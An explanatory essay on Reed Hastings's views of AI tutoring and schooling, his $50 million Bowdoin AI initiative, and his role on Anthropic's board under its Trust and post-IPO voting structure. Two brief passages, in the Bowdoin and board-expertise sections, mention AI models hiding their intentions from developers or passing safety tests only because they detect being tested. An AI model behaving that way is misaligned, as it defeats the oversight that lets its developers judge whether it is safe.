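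In 2015 Hastings was cautious. He thought software was best at "subjects with correct answers" and recalled that people in the 1960s had expected television to transform schools. By 2026 he was calling for schools without any "sage on a stage", meaning a teacher who lectures to the whole class. *Netflix Chief Ready To Help DFER Fix Education*, a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, replied that teacher training was already "ushering the sage off the stage" when its author was a student. That is a fair complaint about the slogan, but Hastings's proposal is more drastic. He wants software to do nearly all the academic instruction.

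### What an AI tutor does in a lesson

Suppose a nine-year-old writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A simple program marks this wrong and shows the correct answer. An AI tutor can recognise that she added the tops and the bottoms separately. It might ask whether 2/5 is more or less than the 1/2 she started with. Since 2/5 is less, she can see that something went wrong. The tutor then suggests rewriting both fractions as sixths, waits for her to get 5/6, gives her a similar sum without help, and tests her on fractions again two weeks later.

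Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, uses this kind of questioning, according to Wharton's *How AI Can (Actually) Transform Education*. By contrast, pupils at Alpha School, a network of 46 American private schools that interests Hastings, spend two hours a day learning core subjects with software. It supplies "personalized lesson plans and assessments, not chatbots", co-founder MacKenzie Price told Krudy and Miller in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?*. The system records details such as pauses and guesses, and builds a profile of each pupil over months. Adults called guides motivate the pupils, who spend the rest of the day on other activities.

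Hastings wants a similar division of labour. Teachers would run play and projects and become experts in social and emotional learning, while software would teach whatever schools test. Alpha charges up to $75,000 a year. On *Possible*, Hastings compared it to Tesla's expensive first sports car and said he expected cheaper versions to follow.

Hastings no longer expects specialised programs like DreamBox to do the teaching. In October 2026 he predicted that within two or three years people would talk to a humanlike AI avatar, and that tutoring would come from "the general intelligence of AI being that much better" (Downes (2026), in *A Conversation with Reed Hastings on AI, Education, and the Future*). A general AI system would have far broader knowledge than DreamBox did, but it would also do a child's homework on request unless someone restricted it.

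### Could children learn twice as much?

Hastings is funding an experiment that will give 50 ordinary second-graders a human tutor each for the whole school day, for a year, at about $100,000 per child. He hopes the result will give AI developers a target. He suspects the children will learn twice as much as usual, which he said "roughly means" that an eighth-grader would know as much as a typical high-school student does now.

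Those two claims don't match. A child who learned at twice the normal speed from kindergarten would cover 18 years of material by the end of eighth grade, but American schooling from kindergarten through high school lasts only 13 years. To match a high-school graduate by the end of eighth grade, the child would need to learn at about 1.4 times the normal speed.

Doubling would be a very large effect. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Hill et al., 2008) found that American children gain about one standard deviation in reading and in mathematics between the end of first grade and the end of second, so the tutored children would have to gain about two. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations. Most of those programmes offered a few hours a week, so full-time tutors may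 well do better. But the experiment will measure what human tutors can do, and the results may not apply to software, because a seven-year-old who works hard for an adult she likes may ignore a tablet.

Hastings cites chess as evidence that software can match them, saying that AI tutoring is producing more talented young players. Chess suits software unusually well because a program can judge every move almost perfectly, which it can't do for the arguments in a history essay. Young chess players have also usually chosen to play.

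The best evidence for adaptive software comes from Delhi. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) held a lottery among 619 pupils for free places at after-school centres that used a program called Mindspark. After four and a half months, the winners were ahead by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi. Staff at the centres also taught small groups, so the gains can't all be attributed to the software. Still, the result supports Hastings's hope of exporting AI teaching to places like Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi. He points out that people's phones there run much the same apps as Americans' phones do. Justin Reich warned on a podcast from the Ryan Institute that new classroom technology tends to benefit affluent people most.

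Chatbots can hurt learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm but didn't raise exam scores. Krudy and Miller described a similar pattern among more than 27,000 Chinese high-school students. Those who used AI did better on homework and sharply worse on exams. Scores dropped most among students who seemed to let AI do the work. About a fifth of the students benefited.

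Krudy and Miller found that studies of AI's effect on learning have had mixed results. Those results give little support for rebuilding the school day around AI, though the studies inevitably tested older models than the ones Hastings has in mind.

Alpha's results don't settle the matter. The school says it ranks in the top 1% of American schools and its pupils learn twice as fast, but Krudy and Miller noted that nobody had independently verified its numbers. Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, told them the figures cover only part of a school year and adjust only for pupils' scores at the start of the autumn term. Families who can pay $75,000 also differ from others in many ways. An Arizona charter school now uses Alpha's software, and public schools in Texas are trying it. If one of these schools had more applicants than places and admitted pupils by lottery,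 researchers could compare the applicants who got in with those who didn't.

Many students may not use an AI tutor. Whiteboard Advisors (2026) contrasted Hastings's talk with an article in The Atlantic by Jenny Anderson and Mike Goldstein, who pointed out that use of Khanmigo had stalled even as far more pupils gained access. Naim (2026), in *We built the AI study tool every parent wants*, wrote that almost nobody used his company's product either, and concluded that motivation comes from people. His company is a tutoring marketplace, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits Khanmigo's stalled use. Alpha can answer this objection by pointing to its adult guides, but the objection is more serious for the cheap version that Hastings wants to send to poor countries, where the adults would be the most expensive part.

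### What Bowdoin is doing with $50 million

Hastings's largest public commitment to the humanities is at Bowdoin, where a mathematics professor, Steve Fisk, first encouraged him to study AI. On March 24, 2025, the college announced his $50 million gift, the largest in its history, to create the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity. In Bowdoin's *Announcing the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity*, Hastings said its purpose was to help students and faculty "critically examine, thoughtfully utilize, and ethically shape AI's trajectory". The Bangor Daily News quoted him as saying that as AI becomes smarter than humans, people will need "some deep thinking to keep us flourishing".

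In *A new gift and initiative* (2025), Bowdoin College's president, Safa Zaki, described the gift as an endowment, which means the college invests the money and spends part of the return. At an assumed spending rate of 4.5%, the $50 million gift would provide $2.25 million a year. The initiative's biggest commitment is ten new faculty posts. If each costs $175,000 a year with benefits, also an assumption, they would take $1.75 million and leave about $500,000 for everything else.

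A year after the announcement, Bowdoin had filled three of the ten posts, in philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. It planned to announce the other seven by the end of spring 2026 and start hiring that autumn. It had also made more than thirty faculty grants of between $165 and $5,000, according to Bowdoin College's *From Vision to Impact* (2026). By the end of the academic year the total had reached 57, according to the initiative's faculty committee (Abel, Cooper and colleagues, *Report of the Hastings Advisory Committee for AI and Humanity*). Given the limits on each type of grant, the 57 grants can't have cost more than about $230,000 in total, roughly a tenth of the estimated yearly income.

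Some of the faculty money is paying for posts that departments wanted anyway. The philosophy department's chair told The Bowdoin Orient that it had narrowly missed out on an ordinary post before the college invited it to apply for a Hastings one (*Hastings Initiative progresses with campus outreach and continues to allocate funds*, 2025). Neuroscience encouraged candidates for another opening to apply for its Hastings post too. The committee wanted each new professor to use AI thoughtfully, examine it critically or offer ethical guidance on it, but imposed no extra duties because those could hurt their chances of tenure. This is considerate towards junior staff, but it gives the initiative little control over how much they work on AI.

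Students must take an ethics course with eight interactive chapters before they can use Bowdoin's AI tools. The college says surveys show that students think more about ethical issues afterwards. But Eric Gaze, who directs its quantitative reasoning programme, says few students have bothered to unlock LibreChat, the college's platform, when they could use ChatGPT for free. Students who use ChatGPT instead skip the ethics course.

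In October 2025 the editorial board of the student newspaper, The Bowdoin Orient, complained that it was unclear how people could use the money and that only faculty could apply for the grants the college had publicised. It also asked the college to consider "the ethics of promoting AI" (*The responsibility of the Hastings Initiative*, 2025). The college responded to the complaint about eligibility in February 2026 by offering students grants of up to $1,000, and approved 24 in the first round. On the ethics, Eric Chown, the initiative's faculty director, told the Orient that he sympathised with people who were eager to use AI, people who wanted to avoid it and people who thought it actively harmful. He said it would be "a real accomplishment" if students just paused to ask whether using a chatbot was worth it.

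AI has also caused distrust between students and teachers. Abel and colleagues wrote that faculty worried about students handing in AI-written work, while students worried about faculty using AI to grade their work. They recommended that every course state what role AI plays in it and why.

The initiative mostly studies how people use AI and how it affects them. One student is researching how competitive pressure affects men's and women's adoption of AI, and another is testing whether information about AI's environmental costs changes behaviour. The first year's theme was health, and the next is creativity. Some of the work is practical, such as the committee's workshops on Claude Cowork, which is made by Anthropic, where Hastings is a board member. There is no sign that he asked for the workshops, and LibreChat also offers other companies' models.

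None of the activities on the committee's list for 2025–26 is technical alignment research, such as testing whether a model hides its intentions from its developers. One student is inventing an algorithm that could make AI more efficient, which is a different problem. The closest item is a visit by Brian Christian, who has written a book about alignment. The list is an odd fit with Hastings's talk that same March of "fighting for the survival of humanity". Bowdoin teaches undergraduates and has no doctoral programme to train alignment researchers, whereas $2.25 million a year could support a small team of them elsewhere. Bowdoin's graduates may go on to write better laws or run AI companies more carefully, but a student who arrived in autumn 2026 won't graduate until 2030.

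## The seat on Anthropic's board: how he was appointed and what a director can do

On May 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of the company's management and investors, had appointed Hastings to the board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, cited Hastings's leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to "addressing AI's societal challenges". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his "focus on the human impact of technology". Hastings said he was joining because he believed in Anthropic's "approach to AI development".

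The announcement emphasised Hastings's giving, and neither Shah nor Amodei mentioned alignment or catastrophe. Hastings has supported East African farmers and subsidised internet access in Rwanda, where he helped launch a scheme that sold smartphones for $16, according to TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors*. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, so this giving probably mattered more to him than it would to most people who recruit company directors.

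### What the law asks of the directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors must also consider the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects.

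Suppose testers find that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, and that delaying it by three months would cost $5 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary company could order the delay, but they would have to defend it as good for shareholders in the long run, perhaps because a disaster would bring lawsuits. Anthropic's directors could order it even if they expected shareholders to lose money overall. They could also release the model. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires only that they be well informed, have no conflicts of interest, and reach a decision that some sensible person might approve.

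The public can't do much to enforce the purpose, because only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. In a listed company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue the directors for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit. The law therefore allows Anthropic's directors to put safety first but doesn't require them to, so a great deal depends on who picks the directors.

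### How the Trust got its majority

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023. The board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. A majority of the trustees now appoints each new one after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the company pays them only for their time, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*.

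The Trust holds a special class of stock that has no claim on profits but carries the right to elect directors. This right covers a growing share of the board and eventually a majority (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026). Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, became the Trust's first appointee in 2024. Hastings was the second, which meant the Trust had chosen two of five directors. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026, making it three of six (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*, 2026). After Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined later, Anthropic said that Trust appointees made up a majority of the board, with four of its seven directors.

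That majority didn't last long in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong dated October 7, 2026, listed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as the Trust's directors and its fourth seat as vacant, so Kreps had evidently left. The board now had three Trust appointees and three directors elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. Under the company's charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei's side would have won if the two groups had disagreed.

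### What one director can do

The trustees choose directors, but the board makes the company's largest decisions, such as hiring or dismissing the chief executive and approving new shares and major deals. Hastings has one vote on the board and owes the company and its shareholders the same legal duties as every other director. The trustees can remove him but can't tell him how to vote.

If Hastings wanted to delay the model that is good at breaking into computers, he could ask for its test results, because Delaware law entitles directors to see records that bear on their work. He would then need the votes of three other directors to make a majority of the seven. With all four of the Trust's seats filled, its appointees could order the delay without any founder's vote, and they could replace Dario Amodei as chief executive if he refused. If Hastings lost the vote, he could take his concerns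 to the trustees or resign. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on AI's risks but have no vote on a release. They could only replace the directors in their four seats, which would probably take longer than launching the model.

Even if directors won a vote to overrule Anthropic's founders, they might not be able to enforce the decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic's staff could also find work at a rival, so the directors would have to persuade employees and investors that they were right.

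Money could influence directors more than trustees, because directors may own shares. Each co-founder has about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those are worth about $20 billion at the IPO price of $83, although each founder has pledged to give away 80%. Companies usually pay outside directors partly in stock, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists Anthropic's policy on directors' pay among the 33 exhibits. If Anthropic pays Hastings in stock, a delay that lowers the share price would cost him money but not the trustees. He is already a billionaire, so this would probably matter less to him than to most directors.

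### What going public changed

Anthropic (2026) completed its sale of shares to the public on November 20, 2026. The founders gained control of the seats that shareholders elect, and the Trust kept its four:

| Seats | Directors on October 7, 2026 | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Holders of common stock | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
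| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Investors with voting preferred stock | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single share, held by a company the seven of them own. It applies to most matters that go to shareholders. If every public shareholder voted to replace Razavi and the founders wanted to keep her, she would stay by 50.1% to 49.9%. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no vote on general matters.

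The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders had never had extra votes and wanted them as protection against outside shareholders. Hastings already had that protection because the Trust elects him. An investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can't vote him out, and the founders can't either in an ordinary election.

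The Trust itself is less secure, because Anthropic provided when creating it that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that under the new structure the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust protects the company's purpose well against Wall Street but poorly against the founders and employees. That may be the wrong way round for safety, since an independent board is supposed to check the judgement of the people building the technology.

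Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the founders hold most of the votes. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or to leave executive pay and board nominations to independent directors. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and her brother Dario runs the company, so the Trust's appointees are the main outside check on them.

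Delaware law requires a board to approve a change to the company's charter before shareholders vote on it. Anthropic's board must therefore have approved the founders' special share, but how Hastings voted has not been disclosed. His votes on going public and on creating a charitable fund have not been disclosed either. Anthropic put about 5% of its shares into the fund, worth some $70 billion at the offer price. The fund will give to charities and may help workers who lose their jobs to AI. That would fit Hastings's view that AI's gains should be shared, but there is no evidence that the fund was his idea.

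### Experience without expertise

The best argument for having Hastings on the board is that he has already run a company through very fast growth. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz called that a slowdown. Few people have had to keep hiring, reorganising and changing the main product at close to that speed.

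He also knows how little outside directors can learn from a polished presentation every few months. *Netflix Approach to Governance* (Larcker and Tayan, 2018) describes how Netflix directors sat in on senior managers' meetings and read long memos with links to the underlying data. Hastings could propose a similar arrangement at Anthropic without knowing how to train a model. It would let directors hear safety researchers disagree with each other before management settled on a conclusion.

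Hastings has no record in AI safety research, and his master's degree dates from 1988. Soon after the appointment, some people who worry about catastrophic risk asked whether he had ever said anything about it. He had spoken of humanity's survival two months earlier, but that doesn't qualify him to judge technical evidence. If a model passes its safety tests, the directors need to know whether it is safe or passed only because it detected that it was being tested. Hastings can ask, but he would have to rely on specialists for the answer, and most of those available to him work for Dario Amodei.

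The Trust's other appointees don't fill the gap. Kreps came from software and Liddell from corporate finance. Narasimhan has the most relevant background. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which involves deciding when the evidence is good enough to release something that could hurt people. But drug trials follow methods that regulators have refined for decades, and AI developers have no methods as reliable. Dario Amodei has published research on AI safety, but he is one of the people the outside directors are there to supervise. The board could hire independent advisers, but appointing an alignment researcher would be better, and Kreps's departure gave the trustees an opening to do so.

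Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggests that the need is growing. He saw the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and thought Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. He also concluded that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Directors may soon have to decide how much of the next model an existing model should design, and experience running a streaming service won't help much with that.

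Mowshowitz described the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support that description. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, but he left in 2024. The four trustees in late October 2026 were Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, none of whom is an alignment researcher.

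Critics also doubt that the trustees would act against Anthropic's interests. The trustees consult the company when they choose new trustees, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Cuéllar left the Trust that August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A future trustee who wants a job at the company has an incentive to avoid conflict with it, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee. A ban on hiring trustees for a few years after they leave would remove that incentive.

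Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, defended the company when he left the Trust in January 2026, saying he had been impressed by how far its commitment to safety had endured. He had no shares in Anthropic, but people who leave on good terms seldom criticise. A stronger defence is that someone like Bernanke has a reputation that doesn't depend on Anthropic and would suffer if he ignored a scandal. The Trust has not publicly clashed with management, which could mean that the trustees are timid or that they have had no reason to object.

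Some critics suspected in 2025 that the Trust picked Hastings to reassure investors. That may well have been one reason, and it isn't necessarily bad for safety. OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 partly because investors and employees didn't trust their judgement. A warning from the co-founder of Netflix would be harder to dismiss, though he would have to be willing to give one.

His record on other boards offers a little evidence. He was a director of Microsoft from 2007 to 2012 and of Facebook from 2011 to 2019, and he was still on Bloomberg's board when he joined Anthropic's. Facebook is the closest parallel, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also held most of the votes. In 2016, while Hastings was a director, Facebook's board backed a plan to let Zuckerberg give away most of his shares and keep control, much as Anthropic's founders now can. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped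 the plan the next year. Hastings's vote on the plan is not public either.

Hastings was willing to confront another director. The New York Times reported in 2017 that he had e-mailed Peter Thiel, an investor on Facebook's board, to say that Thiel's support for Donald Trump showed bad judgement and that he would say so in Thiel's performance review. But criticising a fellow director is easier than opposing a founder who controls the company. Thiel stayed on the board until 2022, three years after Hastings left.
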